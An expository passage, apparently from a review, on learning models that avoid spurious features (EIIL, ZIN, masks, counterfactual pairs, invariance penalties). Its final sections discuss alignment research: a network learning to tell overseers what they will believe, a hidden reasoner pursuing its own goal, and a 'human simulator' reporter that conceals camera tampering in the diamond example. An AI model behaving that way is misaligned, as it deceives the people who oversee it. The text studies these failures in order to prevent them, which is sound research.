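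If the reference model relies only on the spurious feature, the ideal division puts the examples where that feature agrees with the label in one group and the counterexamples in the other. The feature's reliability then differs as much as possible between the groups, and the new model learns to ignore it. On Colored MNIST, EIIL reached 68.4% test accuracy without environment labels, slightly above the 65.5% for IRM with them. Creager and colleagues also combined EIIL with a method that gives more weight to the group with the highest loss, and worst-group accuracy rose from 60.3% to 78.7% on Waterbirds and from 61.6% to 67.0% on CivilComments. For CivilComments, though, they tuned every method on worst-group accuracy in a validation set, which requires some group labels.

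EIIL implicitly assumes that ordinary training picks the spurious feature. In the hospital example, a reference model that copied the scanner type (B) would lead EIIL to the right answer. If the reference model copied the cloudiness of the lungs (A) instead, EIIL would put the 800 scans where A is right in one group and the 200 where A is wrong in the other. B is wrong in exactly 20% of each group, so it would look stable and the final model would use it.

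Creager and colleagues demonstrated this failure themselves by changing the share of wrong labels in Colored MNIST. When more than 20% of the labels were wrong, colour predicted them better than shape did, so the reference model used colour and EIIL worked well. When fewer than 10% were wrong, the reference model used shape and did well by itself, but EIIL failed. EIIL worked at every share of wrong labels when the reference model was programmed to use colour. On Waterbirds, partly trained reference models worked better than fully trained ones, probably because networks tend to learn the background first.

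Lin and colleagues tested the same weakness by reversing the roles of shape and colour. In their variant of Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in every environment, and shape is the unstable feature. The table gives test accuracy on both versions.

| Method | Uses environment labels | Shape is core | Colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
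| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL only replaced one prior with another. It learned to ignore colour in both versions, which made it right on the original and wrong on the reversed one.

Chen and colleagues argue that learning without environment labels is possible under two assumptions, stated for graph data. Every spurious feature must differ in reliability between at least two environments, and the core feature must be either more predictive than the spurious one in every environment or less predictive in every environment. The second assumption excludes the hospital example, where B is better than A at one hospital and worse at the other. Both versions of Lin and colleagues' counterexample satisfy the two assumptions, although Chen and colleagues claim that the second assumption deals with it. The 85% feature is the better predictor in every environment,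 whether it is core or spurious. Their method also needs an assistant model that is sensitive to changes between environments, and this model has to supply the missing information.

### Auxiliary information

A designer who lacks environment labels may still know when or where each example was collected. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, uses extra variables of this kind, which they call Z. It learns to group examples by Z so that the groups expose as much instability as possible, and at the same time it trains a model to perform consistently across the groups. To pick out the core features, Z has to meet two conditions:

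- Once the core features are known, no grouping based on Z gives any further information about the label.
- For each spurious feature, at least one grouping based on Z changes the feature's relation to the label.

ZIN can discard a core feature if Z breaks the first condition, and can keep a spurious one if Z breaks the second. For the X-rays, the date of the scan would be a good choice of Z if the hospitals had changed their policy on portable scanners over the years. The patient's blood oxygen level would be a bad choice because it breaks the first condition. Pneumonia lowers it, so it gives information about the diagnosis beyond what the lungs' appearance gives. Grouping examples by label also breaks the first condition, and so does assigning each example to a group individually, the way EIIL does.

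In one test, models had to recognise smiling faces in CelebA, with gender as the shortcut. Ordinary training reached 47.6% accuracy in the worst test environment. ZIN did no better with one auxiliary label as Z, but it reached 63.5% with four labels and 67.3% with seven, including glasses and hair colour. IRM with true environment labels reached 75.0%.

Another task was to identify land cover from satellite data. Models were trained on other continents and tested on Africa. Accuracy was 58.3% for ordinary training, 62.5% for ZIN with climate data as Z, and 66.1% for ZIN with location instead. Lin and colleagues think climate did worse because it helps determine land cover, which breaks the first condition. EIIL got 64.8% with no extra variable, so its assumption seems to have held here.

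The guarantee covers selecting features from a fixed list and some linear mixtures, but not general networks. Chen and colleagues also object that a designer can't check the conditions without further assumptions. Choosing Z takes causal knowledge of the task, just as choosing the lungs over the scanner does.

### How much the environments need to differ

Even with correct environment labels, data from two nearly identical hospitals would reveal little about which features are spurious. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure how much environments differ with a number γ. They hold the core features fixed, find how far the average of each spurious feature moves between environments, and keep the largest movement. γ is the root mean square of these largest movements over all values of the core features.

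In the hospital example, among scans with A = +1, the average of B is 0.48 at Hospital 1 and 0.24 at Hospital 2. The averages for A = −1 are the same with the signs reversed, so γ is 0.24. If the scanner were wrong 19% of the time at one hospital and 21% at the other, γ would be only 0.024.

For their main result, Zhou and colleagues assume that the inputs have d dimensions, of which k are core, and that the label is a linear function of the core features plus Gaussian noise. Each spurious feature is a multiple of the label plus noise, and the multiple depends on the environment. If γ is zero, no amount of data reveals the core features. Otherwise, the number of examples needed from each environment is about

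n* = C · k(d − k) / (|E| · γ²)

where |E| is the number of environments and C depends on matters such as the noise. The factor k(d − k) is how many numbers it takes to specify which k-dimensional part of the input is core. With fewer than half of n* examples per environment, every method has a large error in the worst case. Above twice n*, the best method's squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/γ² and to the total number of examples.

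The square comes from sampling error, which falls only with the square root of the sample size. Detecting a difference a tenth as large therefore takes about a hundred times as many examples, so a few diverse environments can be more useful than many similar ones. With one spurious dimension, two environments with γ = 0.6 need about a thirty-sixth as many examples in total as ten environments with γ = 0.1, or about a seventh as many per environment.

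A large γ is not enough when there are several spurious dimensions. Since γ records only the largest movement, one spurious feature could vary widely while another stayed fixed and continued to look core. The formula therefore also requires the environments to differ in every spurious direction. This takes at least d − k + 1 environments, so "a few" diverse environments may mean quite a lot. For a linear model, this requirement is the same as Rosenfeld and colleagues' requirement that environments outnumber spurious dimensions.

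The requirement is sufficient but not always necessary. Zhou and colleagues ran simulations with 20 features, four of them core, and only four environments. When they raised γ from 0.1 to 0.6, the share of core features among the four their method selected rose from 20%, the rate expected from random guessing, to 100%.

The results on real images are harder to interpret. On CelebA and Waterbirds, the "high diversity" setting removed a spurious correlation that the environments had shared, which also made the shortcut less useful in training. Worst-group accuracy rose for IRM, from 74% to 86% on Waterbirds, but it rose more for ordinary training, from 68% to 84%. The gain could therefore come mostly from the weaker shortcut.

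The theory assumes linear relations, Gaussian data and core features with the same distribution in every environment. It also assumes, without proof, that the problem is well behaved near the right answer. A deep network has to learn its features as well as choose among them, so the formula can help decide which data to collect but can't predict how many images a network will need. As a rough check, Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring how much the correlation between each learned feature and the label varies between environments. If it hardly varies, they recommend looking for more diverse environments before collecting more examples from the existing ones.

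### When the data suffice but the search is too long

A dataset can contain enough information to identify the core features even when there is no practical way to find them. The most direct method is to try every possible set of features. Choosing 4 features from 20 gives 4,845 sets, which a computer can check easily, but choosing 20 from 200 gives more than 10²⁷. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy.

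Zhou and colleagues also prove that, under an assumption, this kind of gap is unavoidable for some problems. They start with a hypothetical dataset in which the label depends on one hidden combination of a few inputs. Exhaustive search can find the combination from a moderate number of examples, but they assume that no fast algorithm can, where "fast" means that running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They then add a spurious feature whose relation to the label differs between two environments. Any fast algorithm that recovered the core feature from the extended data would also solve the original problem, which contradicts the assumption.

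Nobody has proved the assumption. It was motivated by the planted clique problem, which is to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network. Many computer scientists believe this is hard when the group is small. But Zhou and colleagues say their assumption does not follow directly from known results about planted cliques, so it could be false even if that belief is correct.

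The main difficulty in this construction is finding the core feature, which would be just as hard without the added spurious feature. The spurious feature is easy to spot because its correlation with the label changes between environments. The theorem is therefore weaker evidence about removing shortcuts than the paper's title suggests. It also lies outside the linear-Gaussian setting of the sample-size formula, so the two results apply to different data.

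Zhou and colleagues list several kinds of structure that make fast recovery possible. In one, the correlations between spurious features and the label visibly change between environments, while those between core features and the label stay the same. They think Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds roughly fit this description, since each has a simple shortcut that shifts strongly. The shifts in datasets like DomainBed's are subtler and involve many more dimensions, which may be another reason invariant learning gained so little there.

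## Writing down which features are permitted

Environment labels separate core features from spurious ones indirectly, by showing which correlations change. A designer who already knows the spurious feature, or would recognise it on sight, can specify it directly. Methods for doing this differ in how much the designer must know, how much work they take and what happens if the designer makes a mistake.

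### Lists of variables

The simplest specification is a list of permitted input variables. It suits tabular data, where each column has a meaning, such as a patient's age. A designer who knows what the columns mean may be able to write the list in minutes. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built a test case by joining two unrelated datasets, so that each row described a breast tumour in 30 columns and an iris flower in four. A small network classified the rows with 92% accuracy, but this fell to 81% when they removed the iris measurements from the test set. When they penalised the network for using the iris columns, its accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

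Real columns are rarely so easy to sort. Ross and colleagues also describe a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would return to hospital. Asthma puts pneumonia patients at greater medical risk, but the model learned that it lowered the risk, because the patients with asthma in its data had received better care. Deleting the asthma column would prevent this error, but the predictions would then leave out the added risk from asthma. The designer wants asthma to raise the predicted risk, and a list of permitted columns can't specify that. The model could also still use a proxy for asthma, such as a column for inhaler prescriptions if the table had one.

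### Masks over images and text

A mask marks the irrelevant parts of each input, such as regions of an image or tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text. A single list of permitted pixels would not work for most photographs, because the same pixel can show different things in different images. Ross and colleagues used masks of ones and zeros, while *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) also allows values in between, for parts that are only somewhat irrelevant. Training then penalises the model for responding to the masked parts.

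In one experiment, Ross and colleagues added a grey patch to a corner of each picture of a handwritten digit. The patch's shade depended on the digit in the training data but was random in the test data. An unrestricted network got 55% of the test digits right. With the patches masked, it got about 96% right, as the same network did on ordinary digits.

The designer has to know where the core feature is in every annotated image, and marking it takes time. *Mask-guided sample selection for Semi-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2020) estimates the annotation time for a standard set of photographs with 20 object categories. Naming the categories in a photograph takes 20 seconds, adding boxes around the objects brings this to 38 seconds, and outlining the objects pixel by pixel brings it to 240 seconds. For 10,000 photographs, that is about 106 hours for boxes and 667 hours for outlines.

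Not every image needs a mask. In a toy problem with two equally valid rules, Ross and colleagues needed about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the dataset, to switch a network from one rule to the other. Fifty were enough when every training batch included some of them. Rao, Böhle and colleagues found in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) that bounding boxes could guide image classifiers even when only 1% of the training photographs had them.

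A box drawn around a cow also includes the grass between its legs. How much harm this does depends on how the training loss uses the box. Some losses push the model to use every part of the box equally, including the grass. Rao and colleagues favour a loss that rewards the model for relying on the inside of the box without requiring it to use every part. Ross and colleagues expected errors even in careful masks, so they used a soft penalty instead of deleting the masked parts. Masks cannot describe a feature that has no location, such as the length of a reply.

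### Labelled concepts

For features like these, the designer can label each example with the value of the unwanted concept, for instance whether a film review is about a comedy. The designer has to think of the concept, and somebody has to check every example. Yes-or-no labels are fairly quick to give, taking about one second per question in the photograph estimates above. Numerical values are harder, and Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) note in *CIVIL* that people who teach robots find it difficult to put numbers on features. In their system, the teacher attaches physical markers to the objects that matter, such as a coffee cup, and describes the important features in words. After training, the robot works without the markers or the descriptions.

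To turn concept labels into a restriction, a designer can require the model's predictions to be statistically independent of the concept. There is more than one kind of independence, however, and the right one depends on what causes what. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, distinguish two main cases:

- If the label shapes the text, as when a reviewer's opinion determines what they write, predictions should be independent of the concept among examples with the same label.
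- If the text shapes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and the concept and label also share a common cause, predictions should be independent of the concept across all examples.

Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on product reviews, using positive or negative sentiment as the unwanted concept. One task was to predict whether the product was clothing, which belongs to the first case because the product influences the review. They then swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews to see whether the predictions changed. The matching penalty made the model less sensitive to the swaps, while the other penalty made it more sensitive than a model with no penalty. Accurate labels are therefore not enough if the designer gets the direction of causation wrong.

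### Pairs of inputs

Another way is to show the model two inputs that differ only in the unwanted feature and require the same output for both. The designer needs a way to change that feature and nothing else. This can be as cheap as replacing one word, as when "tasty Mexican food" becomes "tasty Indian food" in a test of whether a review is positive. Changing the tone of a whole document is much harder to automate. (Preference data for reward models can include such pairs too.)

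A badly chosen change teaches the model to ignore something it needs. For example, robot developers often randomly distort the colours in camera images so that the robot learns to ignore lighting. Dai and colleagues point out that this can confuse a robot meant to pick up objects of a particular colour.

Some datasets use the opposite type of pair, which changes the core feature and leaves the rest unchanged. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure in which people revise a text until a different label applies, making only the edits that the new label requires. Models trained on both the original and revised texts seemed to rely less on irrelevant words. The people revising the texts don't have to name the spurious feature, which is an advantage over the other forms.

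The drawback is that each edit changes only some of the core features. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give the example of a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The statement "two children are eating something" follows from this, but it no longer does if an editor changes "eating" to "drinking". Because only the verb differs, a model trained on both versions may learn to rely on verbs alone and miss a change from "two children" to "three children".

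Joshi and He fine-tuned a language model on 1,400 examples in which the editors had only inserted words. It reached 79% accuracy on new examples of that kind, but 55% on examples where the edit changed a negation. A model trained on the same number of ordinary examples reached 69% on the negation examples. They also analysed a linear model and found that, under one set of assumptions about noise and signal strength, partial editing does more harm than no editing if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the core signal (measured by its squared strength). Joshi and He cite a study that found the edited pairs cost about as much per example as ordinary data.

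### Verdicts on internal features

People can recognise a shortcut more easily than they can think of one in advance. In *Salient Imagenet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) therefore asked people to judge features that a network had already learned. They used a network trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its inputs, because the neurons in such a network tend to respond to things that people can recognise. For each of 232 image categories, they selected the five neurons in the second-to-last layer that contributed most to the network's prediction of that category.

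Crowd workers looked at the five images that activated each neuron most strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and judged whether the neuron was responding to the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each of the 1,160 combinations of neuron and category, and the majority called 160 of them spurious. One spurious feature was fingers, for the category "band aid". In a follow-up study, the verdicts based on five images also applied to the top 65 with 95% accuracy, so 5,800 judgements yielded masks for more than 52,000 images.

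This efficiency also makes mistakes more serious, because a wrong verdict on a neuron affects every image that activates it, while a bad mask misdescribes only one image. The workers also saw only five of the 2,048 neurons for each category, and a shortcut could rely on the others. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss features with no particular location, such as a person's gender. Another model could replace the crowd workers, but it would need to recognize the same things in the images.

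### How a penalty acts as a prior

To apply the specification during training, whatever its form, we have to express it numerically. One way is to penalise the weights on forbidden features more heavily, which amounts to choosing a prior over the weights.

Take a model with two input features and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is permitted and x₂ is forbidden. The two features are identical in training, and both equal the correct output, so the model fits the data perfectly whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. Now give each weight a normal prior centred on zero, with variances v₁ and v₂. Apart from a constant, the negative logarithm of this prior is

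w₁²/(2v₁) + w₂²/(2v₂)

Minimising this penalty therefore finds the most probable weights among those that fit the data. The solution is w₁ = v₁/(v₁ + v₂) and w₂ = v₂/(v₁ + v₂). If both variances are 1, each weight is 0.5. If v₁ is 1 and v₂ is 0.01, w₂ is 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099.

Both models have zero error in training. Suppose x₂ reverses sign in the test, so that the output is (w₁ − w₂)·x₁. The model with the smaller variance keeps 0.9901 − 0.0099, or 98%, of its correct output. The output of the model with equal variances falls to zero.

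### The rescaling problem

In a network with several layers, this prior can lose its effect even if the penalty formula stays the same. Suppose an unpenalized earlier layer multiplies x₂ by 10. The last layer then needs a weight of only 0.05 to give x₂ an effective weight of 0.5. The penalty on an effective weight w₂ becomes (w₂/10)²/(2 × 0.01), or w₂²/2, the same as with a variance of 1. The share of x₂ therefore returns to one half, and the output again falls to zero when x₂ reverses. The total penalty also falls, from about 0.50 to 0.25, so it does not discourage the change.

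*Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* (2020) describes a common way to select input variables, which is to group the first-layer weights from each input and penalise each group as a unit. *An Equivalence between Bayesian Priors and Penalties in Variational Inference* (2020) relates this kind of penalty, among others, to priors. But Zou and Tian (2026) point out in *GRIP2* that a network can lower the penalty without changing its output, by shrinking its first-layer weights and enlarging the later ones. They therefore penalise the later layers as well.

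This remedy works in the two-feature example. Suppose the earlier layer multiplies x₁ by c₁ and x₂ by c₂, and the loss now includes c₁²/2 + c₂²/2. The smallest penalty for giving x₂ an effective weight of w₂ is then 10·|w₂|, compared with |w₁| for the permitted feature, so the best solution doesn't use x₂. However, this relies on x₂ having its own weights. The grass in a photograph is spread over thousands of pixels, which in other photographs show the cow. No group of weights is specific to the grass, so there is nothing suitable to penalise.

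### Invariance under a change of the feature

The prior should therefore constrain how the network's output depends on the feature, whichever weights are involved. Let x(z) be the input as it would have been if the forbidden feature had the value z. The restriction is then

f(x(z)) = f(x(z′)) for all values z and z′

Veitch and colleagues call this counterfactual invariance. A soft version penalises U(f), here the average of (f(x(z)) − f(x(z′)))² over a chosen set of changes from z to z′. In the two-feature example, changing x₂ from 1 to −1 moves the output by 2w₂, where w₂ is the effective weight, so U is 4w₂². A penalty of 12.5·U is therefore 50w₂², the same as the prior with variance 0.01 imposed on w₂. Multiplying x₂ by 10 or 1,000 in an earlier layer does not weaken this penalty.

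The definition also helps compare the forms of specification. A pair of inputs tests one change directly, and a mask marks the pixels that may change without affecting the output. Concept labels give weaker evidence because x(z′) is usually unobserved. Veitch and colleagues show that an invariant model must satisfy the appropriate independence condition, but satisfying it does not guarantee invariance. Penalties on the output's gradient are only an approximation, since they check very small changes.

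To define x(z′), the designer has to decide what else changes with the feature. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. If the designer forbids sentiment, then under the definition of Veitch and colleagues the model cannot use the detail either, because the detail would have been different if the sentiment had been. They prove that an invariant model can therefore discard information that is useful in every environment. A designer who wants to keep the detail has to define a narrower change, such as swapping adjectives while keeping the length and content the same.

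### Features that are legitimate in some contexts

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) emphasises that relevance depends on the task, so a specification written for one task can be wrong for another. Even within one task, a feature can be relevant to some inputs and irrelevant to others. For example, a robot should ignore a cup's colour unless its user has asked for the red one. A list of permitted variables can't express this, but a mask can, because it applies to individual examples. In the notation above, the designer can average U only over inputs where the feature should make no difference, leaving the model free to use the feature elsewhere. The designer then needs a reliable way to tell the two kinds of input apart, and the model has to learn the distinction too.

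### The cost of forbidding an informative feature

Steinmann and colleagues also distinguish correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. If only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature, forbidding the model to use the signature should barely reduce its accuracy on new photographs, where the signature doesn't indicate the kind of bird. But waterbirds do spend more time near water, so a model that ignores the background loses a useful clue whenever the bird is hard to see.

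Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, measured the harm from removing spurious features. One task was to predict from CelebA photographs whether a person was wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. They trained small networks on 1,000 labelled examples, with or without an extra input indicating whether the person wore earrings.

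| Group | Share of people | With earrings input | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Average accuracy fell by one percentage point and worst-group accuracy rose by 26 points, so a designer who cares about the worst-served group would accept the trade. But accuracy for people who wore both fell by 11 points. A complete restriction would also have a larger effect than the experiment measured, because the earrings were still visible in the photographs.

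More surprisingly, forbidding a feature can reduce accuracy even when the feature adds no information to the core features. In an example adapted from Khani and Liang, the correct output is 2a + 2b, and the spurious feature s equals a + 2b. The only training example has a = 1 and b = 0, so s is 1 and the correct output is 2. If s is forbidden, the solution with the smallest weights is 2a, which ignores b. If s is permitted, that solution is a + s, which equals 2a + 2b and is always correct. Permitting s helps here only by luck, because if s were a − 2b, a + s would equal 2a − 2b, which is worse than ignoring b. In Khani and Liang's test with handwritten digits, the gap between the models with and without the spurious feature shrank with more training data.

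They also studied a classifier for toxic comments, forbidding 17 identity terms such as "gay" and "Chinese". Overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. On non-toxic comments containing "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points, but on toxic ones it fell by 40. Some comments would be toxic about one group but harmless about another, so the terms do carry real information. But some of the labels were biased, including a "toxic" label on a plain statement that a user was gay, so part of the measured loss may come from disagreeing with bad labels.

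Forbidding one feature can also increase the model's reliance on another. In another CelebA test, Khani and Liang gave a model hair colour and earrings as extra inputs. When they removed hair colour, accuracy for people who wore earrings but no lipstick fell from 37% to 33%, because the model relied more on the earrings.

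## When nobody can list the permitted features

Each of these specifications needs a person who can recognise the forbidden feature, whether in a list of columns, a photograph or a neuron. There may be no such person if a network has learned things that its overseers don't understand, or if it answers questions that they can't check. Theorists of AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, worry most about this case.

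### The network's prior and the human prior

In *Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020), alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that the problem comes from the network's prior. He says that a network's inductive biases, such as a preference for small weights, do not resemble the beliefs of a person who has studied the same data, so networks need more data than they should and can generalise in ways nobody wants.

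*Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later exposition, separates two dangers in Christiano's argument, one of which concerns questions that nobody can check. A network could learn to answer them accurately, or to give the answers that would look best to the people training it. The second policy may be simpler because it involves only things that people can verify, so a network biased toward simplicity may learn it and rely on a spurious feature, namely what people will believe.

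The other danger is that a poor prior leads training to find a reasoner with a better prior. Suppose a programming language required every character to be typed ten times. The shortest way to write a long program might be to start with an interpreter for a better language. Similarly, the easiest function for training to find might be one that reasons about the world for itself. Such a reasoner could have its own goal and predict accurately only while doing so served that goal. This argument applies to real networks reasoning about idealised learners that search over all possible programs. It is much more speculative than the first argument, which describes a fairly ordinary shortcut.

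### Learning the prior from human judgement

As a remedy, Christiano proposes having people supply the prior without reading the whole training set. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) explains a simplified version with dog breeds. Every husky in a labelled dataset D is on snow, but some huskies in an unlabelled dataset D* are on grass. The labellers know dogs but can't name all the breeds. Two rules for huskies fit D equally well: "a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "many white pixels in the bottom half of the picture".

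The method searches for a text, Z, that tells people how to label the photographs:

1. People judge how plausible different texts are, which gives Prior(Z). They also judge how likely a label y is for a photograph x if Z is true, which gives P(y | x, Z).
2. Networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgement, since the search needs far more of them than people could provide. The network that imitates the second kind is called f.
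3. A search looks for the text Z* that maximises log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z), where the sum covers all the examples in D.
4. As the search reaches new texts, people judge some of those too, and the networks train on the new judgements.
5. People use Z* to label a random sample of D*, and a network learns from their labels how to label the rest.

The quantity in step 3 is the logarithm of the posterior probability from Bayes' rule, with a constant left out. Suppose people consider the wolf text a thousand times as plausible as the white-pixel text. Both fit D equally well, so the wolf text scores higher by log 1,000, or about 6.9. A labeller who reads the wolf text can recognise a husky on grass. People generalise from snow to grass, so the networks only have to imitate people on examples like those in the networks' training data.

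This prior is still soft, so enough data favouring the white-pixel text would outweigh people's preference. But a text can also explain a correlation. For example, a text stating that huskies look like wolves and that the photographer of D worked in winter would fit D well without misleading anybody about D*.

Barnes calls the method more of a research proposal than an algorithm. Searching over long texts is hard because there is no gradient to follow, and a written guide to dog breeds may teach people less than a few examples would. For harder subjects, Z might have to be as long as a library. Christiano suggested that two AI systems could debate what such a Z implies, quoting small parts of it to a human judge. In later comments on his post, he was less optimistic about very large texts and thought Z would have to reflect the structure of the network it was meant to replace.

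Z could also be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "this neuron detects dog ears". Barnes points out that labelling a snow detector as a husky detector would fit D just as well. People would have to notice that ears, fur and tails contribute nothing to the supposed husky detector. Crowd workers can make such judgements about single neurons in an image classifier, but here people would have to assess a whole network, perhaps on a subject they don't understand.

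One commenter objected that even if the method worked, a model could give catastrophic answers so rarely that none appeared in training. Christiano agreed that the method guarantees only average quality and that rare failures need a separate solution.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Another approach is to let the network learn without restricting its features, then train it to report what it has learned. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this with an imaginary AI system that operates the machinery of a building that protects a diamond. The system's predictor takes camera footage and a plan and predicts what the camera will show next. The system carries out plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. A plan that lets a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera could look perfect, but the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere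 in its computation to predict the false footage.

Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it only on cases where they are sure of the answer. At least two reporters would get all of these right:

- The direct translator finds what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond and expresses it in human terms.
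- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the footage.

The direct translator and the human simulator have the same training loss and differ only when the footage would mislead people. But if some training labels contain human mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces them. Friedl and colleagues (2026) have since defined the problem formally with causal influence diagrams, graphs of how an agent's decisions, information and goals affect one another.

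### Penalties on the reporter

The latent knowledge report considers several regularisers, which are penalties added to the loss to favour the direct translator. It tests them in a game where a "builder" proposes a strategy and a "breaker" looks for any conceivable situation in which it fails. A counterexample shows that failure is possible, even if it is unlikely.

A penalty on complexity may favor the translator over the human simulator, but it could fail if the predictor's concepts are very different from ours. The predictor has already inferred what happened, so the translator only needs to locate that information, while the human simulator needs a model of how people draw conclusions. But if the concepts differ enough, translation could require a long list of correspondences that gets longer as the predictor grows. The human simulator would stay the same size because it depends only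 on people.

Suppose both reporters need 1,000 units of complexity to describe human concepts. The simulator needs another 200 for human reasoning, and the translator needs another 0.1% of the predictor's size for the correspondences. With a predictor of size 100,000, the translator's total is 1,100 and the simulator's is 1,200, so the penalty selects the translator. With a predictor ten times as large, the translator's total is 2,000 and the simulator's is still 1,200, so the penalty selects the simulator.

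A penalty on computation time has a similar weakness. The translator can reuse the predictor's results, while the simulator has to repeat the inference from the footage. But the simulator only has to match the limited reasoning a person would do about each video. Translation time may keep growing with the predictor, in which case the simulator is faster once the predictor is complicated enough. Christiano and colleagues think speed penalties give the translator a real advantage but do not solve the problem by themselves.

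Another regulariser penalises dependence on downstream variables. Events in the building determine what the camera shows, so the footage is downstream of them. The human simulator relies on the footage, so a designer could restrict the reporter to a few of the predictor's activations and reward it for choosing ones further upstream. However, upstream variables also determine what people will see. If one of them represents a plan to play old footage of the diamond, a reporter can still use it to predict that people will think the diamond is safe, just as a model may be able to use an inhaler prescription to predict that a patient has asthma.

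All three penalties could even make matters worse. If the predictor's concepts are unfamiliar enough, "people will say the diamond is there" may be the easiest thing to extract from it, and penalising difficulty would then favour that answer. A more hopeful reply is that the translator should not need to be more complex than the relevant part of the predictor, plus a fixed amount for human concepts. This limits the translator's complexity, but the limit still rises as the predictor becomes more complex.

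Later proposals try to detect the human simulator itself. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes training a second network to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations. If this is easy, the reporter probably contains a model of human reasoning. But a direct translator also needs a detailed model of human concepts, so the test could penalise it too. In another proposal, people ask the reporter to alter the predictor's state so that the diamond is gone but the footage stays the same. If the reporter then reports that the diamond is safe, it is revealed as a human simulator. This test requires people to trust the reporter to make the alteration they asked for.

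People could also check the reporter's answers for contradictions. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some dishonest reporter could always pass, because otherwise the checks would determine the truth without any prior. They call this argument far from watertight. None of their strategies works in the worst case, though Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at about 50%.

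Experiments are more encouraging than the worst-case arguments. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, usually recovered the correct answer anyway, especially from the middle layers. But the researchers already knew the right answers, so the experiment does not test a model whose concepts are foreign to people.

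### Several predictors and a human choice

A designer can also postpone the choice of prior. The idea is to train several models that agree on the training data and differ elsewhere, then ask a person which one is right. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, describe two earlier ways to make models differ. One penalises models whose outputs respond to the same changes in the input. The other, DivDis, trains one network with several outputs, or heads, and makes their predictions as unrelated as possible on a second, unlabelled dataset. For two heads, the main part of such an objective is

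L(f₁) + L(f₂) + λ · I(f₁; f₂)

where L is the loss on the labelled data and I is the mutual information between the heads' predictions on the unlabelled data:

I(f₁; f₂) = Σ p(a, b) · log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is how often the first head predicts a while the second predicts b, p(a) and p(b) are how often each makes its prediction overall, and the sum covers all pairs of predictions.

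Suppose the unlabelled data are 100 photographs of dogs, 25 each of huskies on snow, huskies on grass, other dogs on snow and other dogs on grass. If both heads detect snow, they always agree, and I is log 2, or about 0.69. If one detects snow and the other detects huskies, each of the four pairs of predictions occurs in a quarter of the photographs, so I is log 1, which is zero. The second pair of heads therefore does better on the objective. I would also be 0.69 for two heads that always gave opposite answers, so disagreement alone does not improve the objective.

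The method needs unlabelled data that includes examples where the features predict different labels. It may also fail to produce the right candidate. In the stars-and-moons problem, two heads could learn location and pixel count, leaving out shape.

Armstrong and colleagues applied diversification to the CoinRun problem, in which a policy learns to run right instead of getting the coin. Their algorithm, ACE, is proprietary, so outsiders can't check how closely its objective resembles the one above. After the usual training, ACE explored 50 levels without receiving any reward, with the coin in random positions, and recorded the first 50 time steps of each. It then produced two candidate reward functions, one that gave high scores for reaching the right-hand end and another that gave them for getting the coin.

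A person can choose between the two functions by looking at a typical high-scoring image for each. After the coin function was selected, the agent trained for 100,000 more steps on the new kind of level, using that function as its reward. Armstrong and colleagues then tested the agents on 50,000 other levels.

| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
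| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both reward functions | 65.42% |
| ACE, coin function selected | 71.70% |

The choice supplied one bit of information, and about half of ACE's 12.6-point gain over standard training depended on it. The ACE agent also turned back for a coin where the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. It still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Unlike the standard agent, it had practised on levels of the new kind, which may explain part of the gain.

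Armstrong and colleagues present this as evidence that the wider problem is solvable, but CoinRun makes the human's task unusually easy because anyone can tell a coin from a wall. In the diamond example, the images that best represented the two reporters might both show the diamond safely on its pedestal. A disagreement between the reporters would still be a useful warning, even if nobody could tell which was right.

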